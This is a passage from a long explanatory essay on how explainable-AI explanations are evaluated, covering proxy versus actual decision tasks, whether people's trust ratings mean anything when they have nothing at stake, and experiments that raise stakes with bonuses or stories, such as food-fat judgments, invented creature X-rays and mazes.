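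Part of the final drop is unsurprising, because participants had just received a poor test result. Writing a description made little difference to the crowd workers' ratings, unlike in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments. In a parallel study, where a moderator watched 40 people do the tasks, it lowered ratings from 4.60 to 3.95. These participants spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with about 7 for the crowd workers, so they may have had more opportunity to discover what they couldn't explain.

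The experiment also does not show that explanations caused most of the overconfidence, because people already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any. Chromik and colleagues did not test people's predictions at that point, so it is unclear how much the explanations improved them.

Chromik and colleagues suggest that explanations of single cases encourage people to generalise too far. In one case, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. The effect of one fact in this AI could depend on all the others, but a reader might conclude that dependents always lower the risk by about 7 points.

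People's sense of how well they understand a model can also lag behind their tested understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites an experiment in which showing people a model's inner workings improved their tested understanding but had no significant effect on how well they felt they understood it. Self-ratings can therefore be too low as well as too high, so researchers can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount for overconfidence.

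### Three levels of evaluation

Even a good test of understanding doesn't establish that an explanation helps people do their jobs. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels at which researchers can evaluate explanations:

- *Application-grounded evaluation* uses real people and real tasks. To test explanations for a diagnostic system, researchers have doctors make diagnoses with it. They may shorten or simplify the task to persuade more doctors to take part.
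- *Human-grounded evaluation* uses real people and simplified tasks, and the people can be members of the public. Forward and counterfactual simulation belong here.
- *Functionally-grounded evaluation* uses no people. A program scores explanations by a formal standard, such as how few facts they mention.

Tests at the first level are expensive but give the most direct evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim think functional scores are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that type of model. Baer and colleagues' results illustrate why, since a program would have scored the 70% explanations above the 55% ones, but people did no better with them.

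A simplified task is useful only if it keeps what Doshi-Velez and Kim call the essence of the real task. They leave open which features are essential, but suggest that time pressure and the user's expertise may matter. They also argue that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no significant consequences. By that standard, explanations are unnecessary in the conditions where most explainability studies test them.

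Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy" for the formal standards at the third level. In later work on explanations, a *proxy task* is usually an artificial task that people do in place of the real one, such as predicting the AI's output. In an *actual decision task*, people make the decision that the AI is meant to support.

### Twenty-four plates of food

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared the two kinds of task. They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and simulated an AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. For each of 12 plates, the explanation was four photographs of plates the AI classed as similar. For each of the other 12, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Everyone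 who received explanations saw both kinds, in varying order.

In the proxy task, participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. The analysis covered 183 crowd workers, who received $2 each. After each set of 12 plates, they rated their agreement with "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from 1 to 5.

In the actual decision task, participants decided for themselves whether the plate was over the limit, without seeing its true fat content. The analysis covered 102 other crowd workers, who received $5 each. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 worked without the AI.

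| | Similar examples | Listed ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: stated trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Actual task: stated trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Actual task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the AI more when it gave examples in the proxy task, but more when it listed ingredients in the actual task. In the proxy task, 62% also said they would prefer to use the AI that gave examples, while in the actual task 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients. A designer who relied on the proxy task would have chosen the explanation that people liked less in the actual task.

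However, that designer might have made the better choice by accident. In the actual task, people were significantly better at resisting the AI's mistakes when its explanations used examples, although they trusted the AI less. They felt they understood the AI about equally well with both kinds of explanation, so measuring trust or felt understanding would not have revealed this advantage.

The difference of 15 percentage points comes from few cases. An AI that is right 75% of the time makes three mistakes in 12 plates, so with examples, each person resisted about half a mistake more on average. The relative difference is still large, and it matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

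The 18 people without the AI were right only 46% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. People who saw examples did better even when the AI was wrong, so the examples probably helped them in a way that didn't require knowing much about fat. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who noticed that the four example photographs showed a different food had reason to reject the AI's recommendation and choose the only other answer.

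Explanations also raised overall accuracy from 68% with recommendations alone to 74%. But the AI alone was 75% accurate, so people would have done at least as well by accepting every recommendation.

### The account in terms of mental effort

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to people's reluctance to think harder than they have to. To do the proxy task properly, people had to study the explanations. They rated the ingredient lists as slightly more mentally demanding than the examples (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5), which the researchers suggest is why they preferred the examples. In the actual task, people could accept the AI's recommendation and ignore the explanation. They may have skipped the ingredient lists and followed the AI, or assumed that an AI that gave more complicated reasons was more competent.

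A third study seemed to support this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the actual task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. These preferences resemble those in the proxy task, even though the participants were making real choices about the plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to talk about the explanations made people think about them more carefully, as the proxy task does.

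If 37% of people preferred examples, as in the online version of the actual task, at least eight of eleven would do so by chance only about 2% of the time. But the graduate students in the laboratory also differed from the crowd workers in other ways, including their education and having a researcher present. Many of the students said examples made mistakes easier to spot, yet they accepted more of the AI's mistakes with examples than with ingredients. This is the opposite of the online result, and it is hard to explain if thinking aloud simply made people more careful.

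There is separate evidence that people often ignore explanations. In the student-dropout task of *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of those who took this test, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation before deciding.

The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestions, and quick final answers were no less accurate than slow ones, so skipping the text also did little visible harm. People may read explanations selectively because they often don't need them.

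The reversal in the fat-content experiments may have a simpler account. In the proxy task, people already knew how much fat was on the plate and only had to predict the AI's assessment. In the actual task, they had to estimate the fat themselves, and a list that includes nuts and cream cheese directly helps with that estimate. People may have trusted the ingredient lists because they found them useful. When asked to choose, 68% said the AI that listed ingredients was more helpful. Buçinca and colleagues did not report how mentally demanding people found each explanation in the actual task, so their data can't distinguish this account from theirs.

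### How much the reversal proves

The differences in trust are small, 0.15 points in one direction and 0.24 in the other, but they are unlikely to be due to chance. The two results are 0.39 points apart, and the published test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.12 for that gap. Buçinca and colleagues also say they repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up, and that the main results were again significant. They give no figures for the repetition, so readers can't tell whether the differences were the same size.

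The change of question may not have caused the reversal. Buçinca and colleagues recruited separate groups for the two tasks and did not randomly assign people between them. The tasks also differed in other ways. Only the proxy task showed the true fat content, and only the actual task showed the AI's recommendation. Participants rated their trust after every 12 plates in the proxy task but after every four in the actual task. The experiments show that these differences matter in combination, but not which one reversed people's preferences.

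In the actual task, people trusted the AI more with explanations than without (3.56 against 3.17). The proxy task had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether it would have shown the same effect. Only the ranking of the two explanations changed between the two tasks.

Buçinca and colleagues classify their actual task as application-grounded because members of the public might use such an AI to judge their food. But the participants were crowd workers looking at photographs of food they weren't going to eat. Someone with a medical reason to avoid fat would have more to lose from a wrong answer and might read the ingredient list much more carefully.

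Stakes were therefore trivial in both tasks, and the study can't show what happens when they rise. But preferences reversed between the two tasks even though they used the same photographs and nearly the same explanations, so it is risky to assume that a simplified task preserves the results of the real one. Experiments that vary the stakes are needed to test whether raising them has a similar effect.

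### Whether understanding produces trust

According to Baer and colleagues, theories of how explanations work usually assume that people first learn how the system works, then use that understanding to judge when to rely on it. If that is right, an explanation that improves tested understanding should change reliance, and one that doesn't should have little effect on it.

Understanding a model does not always increase trust in it, however. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when misleading explanations hid the bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

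The house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues measured both understanding and reliance. In the first part, participants saw the AI's price estimate for each of 20 houses, with or without an explanation, and then estimated the true price. In the second part, they saw 20 more houses without the AI's estimate or an explanation, and guessed both the true price and what the AI would say. In the third part, they chose between the AI's estimate and their own for 30 houses.

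The only explanations that raised reliance were counterfactuals that gave a range of values. In the first part, they were also the only explanations that brought people significantly closer to the true price than no explanation did. Röber and colleagues conclude that these explanations improved both understanding and trust.

But the first part is a doubtful test of understanding. The AI's estimate was on the screen, and the AI was generally more accurate than the participants, so they could come closer to the true price by staying closer to the AI's figure, even if they didn't understand the AI at all.

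The second part was a better test because people had to predict the AI without help, and none of the explanations made a significant difference there. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that understanding seems to have transferred only to a limited extent. *Incremental XAI* (2024) similarly found that explanations of single cases helped people while they could see them, but not when they faced new cases without them.

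People who had seen ranges relied on the AI more but were not measurably better at predicting its estimates. This is evidence against the idea that understanding produced their trust, but it is not decisive. In the second part, everyone learned the AI's actual estimate after each house, so people without explanations could also learn how it behaved, which may have made the groups more alike.

Röber and colleagues find some support for the idea that better understanding increases trust, because women estimated prices more accurately than men and also chose the AI more often. But they did not measure participants' confidence in their own judgment. Low confidence could also explain the difference, since someone who doubts her own estimates may both stay closer to the AI's figure and choose the AI more often.

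The trials with three facts hidden pose the clearest difficulty for the idea that knowledge of the AI is enough to produce trust. In those trials, people who had seen ranges no longer chose the AI more often, even though hiding the facts did not change what they had learned about it in the first two parts.

Explanations may have had little room to increase how often people chose the AI, since even people who had never seen an explanation chose it in most of these trials. Participants' chance of winning a £50 gift card depended on their score whether or not facts were missing, so a difference in incentives can't explain the change.

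## Why a low-stakes result may not carry over

Participants in the experiments described so far could lose a small bonus or a chance at a gift card, and often nothing at all. Critics who doubt that such results apply to real loans, diagnoses or car journeys can argue in four steps:

1. Trust requires vulnerability, so a person who has nothing to lose isn't trusting the system.
2. Most studies leave participants with little to lose.
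3. How people use an explanation depends on what they could lose.
4. A trust result from such a study is therefore weak evidence about high-stakes use.

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review of research on AI tools for programmers, warns that findings from a low-risk scenario might not generalise to a high-risk one, such as safety-critical software. Low-stakes findings are still weak evidence about high-stakes use, and they may hold there.

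### Trust with nothing at risk

Jacovi and colleagues define trust so that a person trusts an AI system when she believes it will keep to a "contract" and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The contract is whatever she depends on the system for, such as predicting defaults accurately or treating two groups of applicants alike. She is vulnerable only if she sees an outcome as both possible and undesirable. Someone who thinks the system can't fail, or doesn't care if it does, may still use it without trusting it in this sense.

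For a study to measure trust, the participant must also depend on the system to some extent, because someone who already knows the answer loses nothing when the AI gets it wrong. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that experiments that simply ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task "evaluate neither trust nor trustworthiness".

This standard would exclude a lot of research. Jacovi and colleagues applied it to ERASER, a collection of seven text datasets that researchers use to test explanations. They rated each dataset's task by how serious a mistake would be and by how long the text takes to read, which is a rough sign of how much a person would depend on help. Only two or three tasks were suitable for studying trust. One of these is to decide whether a randomised trial found that a treatment had an effect. Jacovi and colleagues used their judgment to set the cut-offs, and they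 add that even an easy task may require trust if the stakes are high.

Suppose a healthy woman reads about a surgical robot, including an explanation of how it plans an incision, and rates her trust in it at 5 out of 7. The robot will never operate on her. On Jacovi and colleagues' account, she doesn't trust it, because nothing it does can harm her. Her rating probably reflects how reliably she thinks it would operate on somebody else.

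Jacovi and colleagues accept that people can judge a system without being at risk from it. An expert can check whether a model reasons properly, much as a teacher assesses a student. But the woman isn't an expert and hasn't inspected the robot, so her rating measures only how trustworthy it seems to her.

In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of research methods, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) give the example of a patient with a mild illness who accepts a treatment that is unlikely to have serious side effects. They would call her attitude "confidence", because she expects only to benefit and so doesn't consider any alternatives. If the treatment could seriously harm her and she still follows the doctor's advice after weighing the alternatives, she trusts it.

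Expected reliability is still worth measuring. The people who watched Scharowski and colleagues' videos were never going to ride in either car, but they rated the careful car far above the careless one. An explanation that makes a robot seem more reliable to healthy readers may well do the same for patients. In terms of the model from *Trust Us*, the healthy woman's rating measures her attitude to the robot but is little help in predicting how she would weigh that attitude against a risk to herself.

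The claim that trust requires vulnerability is therefore mainly about whether to call such ratings measures of trust. The ratings could still predict how patients would respond. To argue that they don't, critics also need to claim that people respond differently to the same explanation when they have something to lose.

### What participants can lose

Vereschak and colleagues found 83 papers, published between 2005 and January 2021, that report results about trust from experiments in which a person makes the final decision with an AI's help. Only 22 of these papers define trust, and they use 11 different definitions. Three of the definitions mention vulnerability, including Lee and See's, which ten of the 22 papers use.

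Twelve studies included no element of vulnerability. In 20 of the 65 quantitative studies, participants' decisions had some real consequence. Money was at stake in 12 of these, but only four both paid for success and deducted money for mistakes. In three others, participants had to wait a few seconds after a wrong decision.

Virtual consequences were much more common. In 48 studies, participants could lose game points, crash a simulated car or injure imaginary people. Vereschak and colleagues say it is unclear whether such consequences make anyone feel vulnerable, since participants know that researchers aren't allowed to hurt them. In one simulated emergency evacuation, participants rated the situation's credibility 1.5 out of 7. But findings from experimental economics suggest that people behave more realistically if a simulation is immersive enough.

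Two of the survey's 16 guidelines address this problem. One is to make sure participants have something at stake in the outcome of the task, such as money. The other, for studies that use virtual consequences, is to assess how likely participants are to behave realistically by checking how immersive the task is and how engaged they are.

Payment was still simple in many later studies. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies from before the end of 2023 in which crowd workers made decisions with an AI's help. They report that 52 mention a bonus and 41 mention only a basic fee, although their other totals imply 36 for the second group. The bonuses they quote are mostly small. One experiment paid 5 cents for a correct final prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. Only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how payment might have affected the results.

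A more serious scenario does not give participants more to lose. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants read a medical scenario and judged a technician, who in some versions had an AI assistant. They gave an overall trust rating from 1 to 100, the same scale as in an earlier study about advising. They received $4.50 for about 14 minutes' work. Moving from advising to medicine raised the stakes in the story, but no participant was going to receive the treatment.

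Researchers can expose participants to a real but small loss. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), each participant received 100 points, convertible into a cash bonus, and chose how many to send to an AI. The AI received three times that number and decided how many to return. A participant who sent 60 points would finish with 130 if the AI returned half of its 180, but 40 if it returned none. The researchers told participants that the AI would try to maximise its own points, so sending any was a risk. The number of points sent measures willingness to depend on the AI more directly than a rating does, but nobody could lose more than a bonus.

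These surveys support the claim that most participants have had little to lose. But they cover experiments on trust and on decisions made with AI, not just those that test explanations, and neither includes work published after 2023.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

Stakes can rise in several ways, and a bonus for study participants reproduces only some of them. The size of the loss is the easiest to vary because researchers can set it in cents.

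*Who bears the loss* is harder to reproduce in a study. A loan officer who wrongly refuses an applicant may lose very little, while the applicant loses the loan. A participant working for a bonus alone bears the loss from her mistakes. Even among the studies with virtual consequences in Vereschak and colleagues' survey, the harm fell on the participant in 29 and on other people in only nine.

*Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo a mistake. Wrongly refusing a loan does less harm if the bank can reconsider the application the following week than if the applicant has already lost the house she wanted to buy. Somebody also has to notice a mistake before anyone can reverse it. In 60% of the quantitative studies that Vereschak and colleagues surveyed, participants received feedback immediately after deciding. A loan officer may wait months or years to learn that a borrower has defaulted,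 and may never learn that an applicant she refused would have repaid.

*Accountability* means that people have to justify a decision to someone who can penalise them for it. This can make an explanation valuable for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A loan officer, for example, can copy the explanation into the file, so she may prefer one that sounds defensible to one that shows how doubtful the case is.

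*Time pressure* can keep people from reading an explanation carefully even when the stakes are high. A doctor in an emergency department may have more at stake than a loan officer but less time to read. A passenger in a car that brakes suddenly may have no time at all.

Results from an experiment with a large bonus could apply in part to people who invest their own savings on an AI's advice. They would apply less well to a nurse who has two minutes to decide something that affects somebody else's safety and will have to account for the decision afterwards.

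### When checking pays

A simple rule illustrates why the size of the loss might change how people use an explanation. It isn't a finding about how people think, and few would do the calculation. Checking an explanation pays when:

(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance that checking reveals it) × (loss) > effort of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, and a person who studies its explanation for a minute will notice half of its errors. If her time is worth $12 an hour, the minute costs her 20 cents. When a mistake costs 10 cents, checking saves her an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 cents, or 1 cent, so she would do better to ignore the explanation. When a mistake costs $10,000, the same minute saves her an average of $1,000. Checking is worth her time once a mistake costs more than $2.

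A sensible person could therefore ignore an explanation in an experiment but study it closely at work. The experiment would then measure her response to an explanation she had barely read. This may have happened often in the student-dropout task, where many decisions took only a few seconds.

The result also depends on whether the explanation can reveal an error:

| Chance that checking reveals an error | Average saving if a mistake costs 10 cents | Average saving if a mistake costs $10,000 |
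|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 cent | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 cents | $2 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

An explanation that is always a fluent argument for the AI's answer, right or wrong, might belong in the last row. Raising the stakes can't make it useful, however carefully people read it. The middle row is more surprising, because with $10,000 at stake, an explanation that reveals one error in a thousand is worth 20 cents' worth of effort. Close attention to an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is good.

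The rule leaves out false alarms. Suppose checking also leads the person to reject one in eight of the AI's correct answers, and each of these mistakes does as much harm as accepting a wrong answer. The AI is right 80% of the time, so she wrongly rejects 10% of all its answers. The harm cancels out the benefit of rightly rejecting another 10%, so checking brings no net benefit, whatever the stakes.

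### When fear of error leads to deference

People may also follow an AI more readily when they have more to lose. Suppose a loan officer thinks she is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, but she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. If a mistake costs her 10 cents, she can expect to lose an extra 2 cents per decision by following her own judgment instead of the AI's. She might accept that because deciding for herself is more interesting. If a mistake costs $10,000, she can expect to lose an extra $2,000 per decision, which gives her a strong reason to defer to the AI.

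Accountability can have the same effect. Suppose the officer is 70% sure the AI is wrong about an applicant, but her manager will blame her three times as much for wrongly overruling the AI as for wrongly following it. If the blame for wrongly following it counts as 1, her expected blame is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for overruling it and 0.7 for following it. She protects herself by accepting a recommendation she thinks is probably wrong. In a workplace where professionals answer personally for every error, whatever the AI recommended, she would not have this reason to defer and might refuse to use the system.

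Whether people check or defer may depend largely on whether they can recognise an error. Higher stakes give them more reason to study an explanation that lets them do so. Without such an explanation, higher stakes give them more reason to follow whichever source they think is more accurate, at least when nobody is assigning blame.

If people check more when mistakes have serious consequences, low-stakes studies overstate how often people would follow a wrong recommendation in practice, but if people defer more, the studies understate it. Kaur and colleagues cite one experiment in which rewards affected overreliance and another in which the amount at stake had no effect on lay people's trust, though the second tested only a limited range.

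### An empty reason at the copying machine

A well-known psychology experiment seems to show that people accept a reason without much thought when little depends on it. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a university in New York. An experimenter with either 5 or 20 pages asked to use the machine before them. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason (being in a rush), and others an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

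| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Big favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues found that an empty reason worked as well as a real one when someone asked for a small favour, but no better than no reason when the favour was big. They concluded that people respond to small requests out of habit and pay attention to the reason once agreeing takes some effort. By analogy, an explanation with no useful content might increase trust in a 10-cent task but fail to do so when the decision matters.

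The samples are too small to establish this pattern, however. According to *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points for small favours and not at all for big ones. The difference between these effects has a standard error of 19 points, so chance could plausibly explain much of it.

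Comparing the real reason with the empty one is a closer test of whether people notice the quality of an explanation. The real reason increased agreement over the empty one by less than 1 percentage point for small favours and by about 18 points for big ones. The difference between these effects, calculated by the same method, is about 17 points, with a standard error of about 16. The real reason also had almost no room to do better for small favours, because 93% of people agreed when they heard the empty one.

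The size of the favour also depended partly on how many pages people had brought. Those asked for a big favour tended to have less to copy, so they may have differed in other ways from those asked for a small one. An experimenter who knew what the researchers expected to find ran half the sessions.

Folkes later reported four studies of the same kind in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In the first, people were less likely to agree if the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they evidently paid attention to the reason. Two further studies at copying machines did not reproduce Langer and colleagues' results, although, according to the blog post, Folkes used different conditions and wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which may be true but is compatible with almost any result.

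Even a successful replication would be only indirect evidence about AI. People who agreed had to wait, but they knew for how long and had little doubt about what would happen. A person who follows an AI's advice usually doesn't know whether she will suffer a loss, and the explanation is supposed to help her find out.

### A month's income for a correct answer

Much larger incentives can make people think for longer without making their answers much better. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi (*Cognitive Biases*, 2023). Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions of a different kind with a bonus for a correct answer. The bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for some students and 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income, for others.

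Some questions had a tempting wrong answer that was easy to check. In one example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10, which would make the bat cost 110 and the two together 120.

Other problems required a less obvious way of thinking. In one, 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. People tend to greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer. The chance is about 8%, because out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive.

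Students who could earn the large bonus spent 39% longer on the questions than those who could earn the small one. Correct answers rose from 38% to about 48% on questions like the bat-and-ball problem, but Enke and colleagues found no significant improvement on any other task. For questions like the one about cancer, their results rule out an improvement of more than about 4 percentage points when the questions gave the information as percentages. The results are less conclusive for a version that gave the same information as numbers of women, with a diagram, where the true improvement could have been as large as 18 points.

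Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people resist a hasty answer but often doesn't give them the right way to think about a problem. In terms of the checking rule, a reward a hundred times larger made people try harder but barely improved their chance of finding a mistake they didn't know how to look for. Similarly, a loan officer with more at stake might notice that an explanation states the wrong income but still miss that the AI has given income far too much weight.

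Enke and colleagues also asked 68 economists and Harvard students to predict the results. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the large one by another 25%. Researchers who study incentives can therefore overestimate how much higher stakes improve people's thinking. This counts against a simple version of the critics' argument, that anyone with enough to lose will see through a bad explanation.

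But the experiment doesn't show that stakes make no difference to trust. Enke and colleagues point out that higher stakes often have large effects in other experiments, where people choose between risks or play strategic games. To rely on an AI, a person must judge whether its answer is right and then decide whether to risk acting on it. Higher stakes could make her much less willing to take that risk without making her any better at spotting mistakes. If so, low-stakes results about whether an explanation helps people spot mistakes would carry over better than results about whether it increases trust.

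The students could only gain money, whereas a passenger or a patient can be harmed. Kaur and colleagues cite prospect theory, a theory of how people choose under risk, which holds that people are more sensitive to losses than to gains. A penalty might therefore have affected the students more than the bonus did, though not necessarily for the better. Vereschak and colleagues warn that very large bonuses can put unnecessary pressure on participants and reduce their motivation.

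### Whether the ranking of explanations changes

Even if stakes change how people use explanations, they may not change which explanation is best. A developer choosing between two explanations mainly needs to know which one is better. If a loan officer reads both more carefully than a crowd worker would, the better one in a cheap online study may still be the better one in the bank. This is the strongest objection to the critics' argument. Every experiment differs from real life in some way, and pointing out a difference doesn't show that it would have changed the result.

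Under the checking rule, the ranking of explanations could change with the stakes. Suppose again that the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Checking a brief explanation takes 5 cents' worth of effort and reveals 10% of the AI's errors, while checking a detailed one takes 60 cents' worth and reveals 60%. If a mistake costs $4, the brief explanation is more useful, because checking it saves an average of 8 cents for 5 cents' worth of effort, while checking the detailed one saves 48 cents for 60 cents' worth. The detailed explanation becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds $5.50. If a mistake costs $10,000, checking the detailed explanation saves an average of $1,200, compared with $200 for the brief one.

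This reversal happens only because the explanation that reveals more errors also takes more effort. If the brief explanation also revealed more errors, it would be the better choice whenever the stakes made checking worthwhile. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, the example photographs took less effort and revealed more errors than the ingredient lists, so the rule gives no reason to expect higher stakes to favour the lists.

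Rankings of explanations by stated trust are less likely to hold when decisions matter. When people barely read either explanation, their ratings may reflect which one looks more professional or is more pleasant to use. There is little reason to expect the same ranking from people who study both because they are worried about making a mistake.

To show that the ranking of explanations changes with the stakes, researchers would have to test the same explanations at both low and high stakes. With two explanations, this requires four groups of participants. Measuring how much the difference between the explanations changes takes about four times as many people in total as measuring the difference itself, with the same precision, in an ordinary two-group study. Langer and colleagues had only 15 to 25 people per group, which is one reason their results remain so uncertain. But a hospital that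 chooses an explanation based on a low-stakes study assumes that the ranking does not change, and it also needs this experiment to support its assumption.

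## Experiments that raise the stakes

Because researchers can't let crowd workers refuse real loans or treat real patients, they have to raise the stakes of an artificial task and see what changes. Five experiments published between 2019 and 2026 did this in different ways. Three of them also varied the explanations, or what people knew about the model's reasoning, which is necessary to test the critics' argument.

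### How researchers create stakes

The most direct way to raise the stakes is to offer participants a larger bonus for correct decisions or threaten a larger deduction for mistakes. This imitates a personal financial loss on a very small scale, but not harm to another person or irreversible harm.

In some of these experiments, no participant actually loses money. Johnson (2025), in *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, offered two groups different bonuses and afterwards paid everyone the larger one. Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, told participants that a poor score could reduce their pay by up to £2, then paid everyone the full basic fee. This is fair to participants, but the threat of losing money raises the stakes only for those who believe it, and people who take part in many online studies may have learned not to.

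A story can describe losses that no researcher could impose, such as a patient's death, but participants know the losses are imaginary. Raising the stakes in a story can also change which error people prefer to make. If a disease is fatal, a false alarm may seem better than a missed case, so people may diagnose it more often without being any more careful.

Researchers can also have participants read about a process that uses AI and rate how trustworthy it seems, without making any decisions themselves. This lets researchers ask about settings such as criminal sentencing, where a real experiment would be out of the question. But participants are in roughly the position of a citizen who hears that the courts use such a system, so their ratings show little about how a judge would use its advice.

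None of the five experiments made participants accountable to anyone for their decisions.

### Diagnosing invented creatures

Johnson used both money and a story to raise the stakes. He wanted a medical task that the public could learn easily but would find hard to master. Participants looked at X-rays of "Blockies", computer-generated animals made of blocks, and decided whether each one had an invented disease. An animal has the disease if it shows at least two of four symptoms: a strongly bent spine, misshapen main bones, a marked difference in shape between two sets of bones, and stretched-out arms.

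The AI was a real image classifier that Johnson trained on 40,000 of these pictures. It was right about 90% of the time on new pictures of the same kind, but only 69% of the time on animals in more extreme postures. Johnson used the extreme postures in the experiment to imitate a system used on cases unlike its training data. Participants judged 40 X-rays, and the AI was wrong on 12 of them.

Johnson recruited 60 people online for a £5 fee. He excluded seven who finished in under 20 minutes, too fast to have read the instructions properly, and lost one person's data. That left 24 in the low-stakes group and 28 in the high-stakes group.

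The high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening, and that the treatment was invasive and would severely distress misdiagnosed animals. A reminder stayed on the screen while they worked, and they could earn a bonus of up to £4.50. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and the treatment simple, and could earn up to £1.50.

Everyone began with a tutorial and practice cases that showed the AI's recommendation and the correct diagnosis. They then diagnosed the 40 X-rays without the AI, then the same ones in a different order with its recommendations. People in pilot studies had not noticed the repetition.

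Johnson expected the high-stakes group to be more accurate, to resist more of the AI's mistakes and to report less trust in it, but none of this happened. The AI's help improved both groups' overall accuracy by about the same amount. On the 12 cases where the AI was wrong, both groups did worse with its help, and the high-stakes group did significantly worse than the low-stakes group. The high-stakes group followed more of the wrong advice even though they took longer to decide. The two groups had taken about equally long when they worked alone.

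Despite this difference in behaviour, both groups reported the same median trust, 3.75 out of 5 on Hoffman's scale. They also gave the same median answer when asked how important it was to diagnose accurately, so the extra time the high-stakes group took is the only sign that they felt the higher stakes.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the word "significant" suggests. Johnson reports an effect size of 0.27 for the difference in resisting wrong advice, which with 52 people corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The evidence for the difference in time is weaker still. In groups this small, the effect size he gives would normally produce a p-value of about 0.1, which doesn't fit well with his report that the result was significant. Johnson says the sample was small and his main aim was to try out the method.

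The bonus rules complicate the comparison further, because the accuracy thresholds differed as well as the amounts. The low-stakes group earned part of their bonus above 60% accuracy and all of it from 75%. The high-stakes group earned nothing below 75% and needed more than 90% for the full amount. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time, enough for part of the small bonus but none of the large one. People in the high-stakes group therefore had a stronger financial reason to overrule the AI, which makes their behaviour more surprising. But anyone who thought 75% was out of reach had no money at stake, so for some people the "high-stakes" condition may have offered less incentive than the low-stakes one.

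Johnson's experiment is evidence about how stakes affect reliance on recommendations given without explanations. It did not test whether an explanation would have helped the high-stakes group use their extra time better.

### Mazes worth one cent or fifty

Johnson had based his prediction partly on an earlier experiment with the opposite result. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they could gain from checking, much as in the checking rule. To test this, the researchers gave people mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that suggested one of them.

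The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. A person who followed the highlighting could therefore find the mistake without solving the maze.

Their fourth study tested the effect of money. Its 114 participants worked on large mazes of 50 by 50 squares. Half saw only the AI's suggestion, and half also saw the highlighted path. Everyone earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

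People followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer was worth 50 cents than when it was worth 1 cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues report a difference of 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), which appears to be on a log-odds scale. If so, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high for 1 cent as for 50 cents. A person who followed half of the wrong suggestions for 1 cent would then follow about 28% of them for 50 cents.

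The highlighted path made a much larger difference. By the same calculation, someone who followed 50% of the wrong suggestions without it would follow about 8% of them with it.

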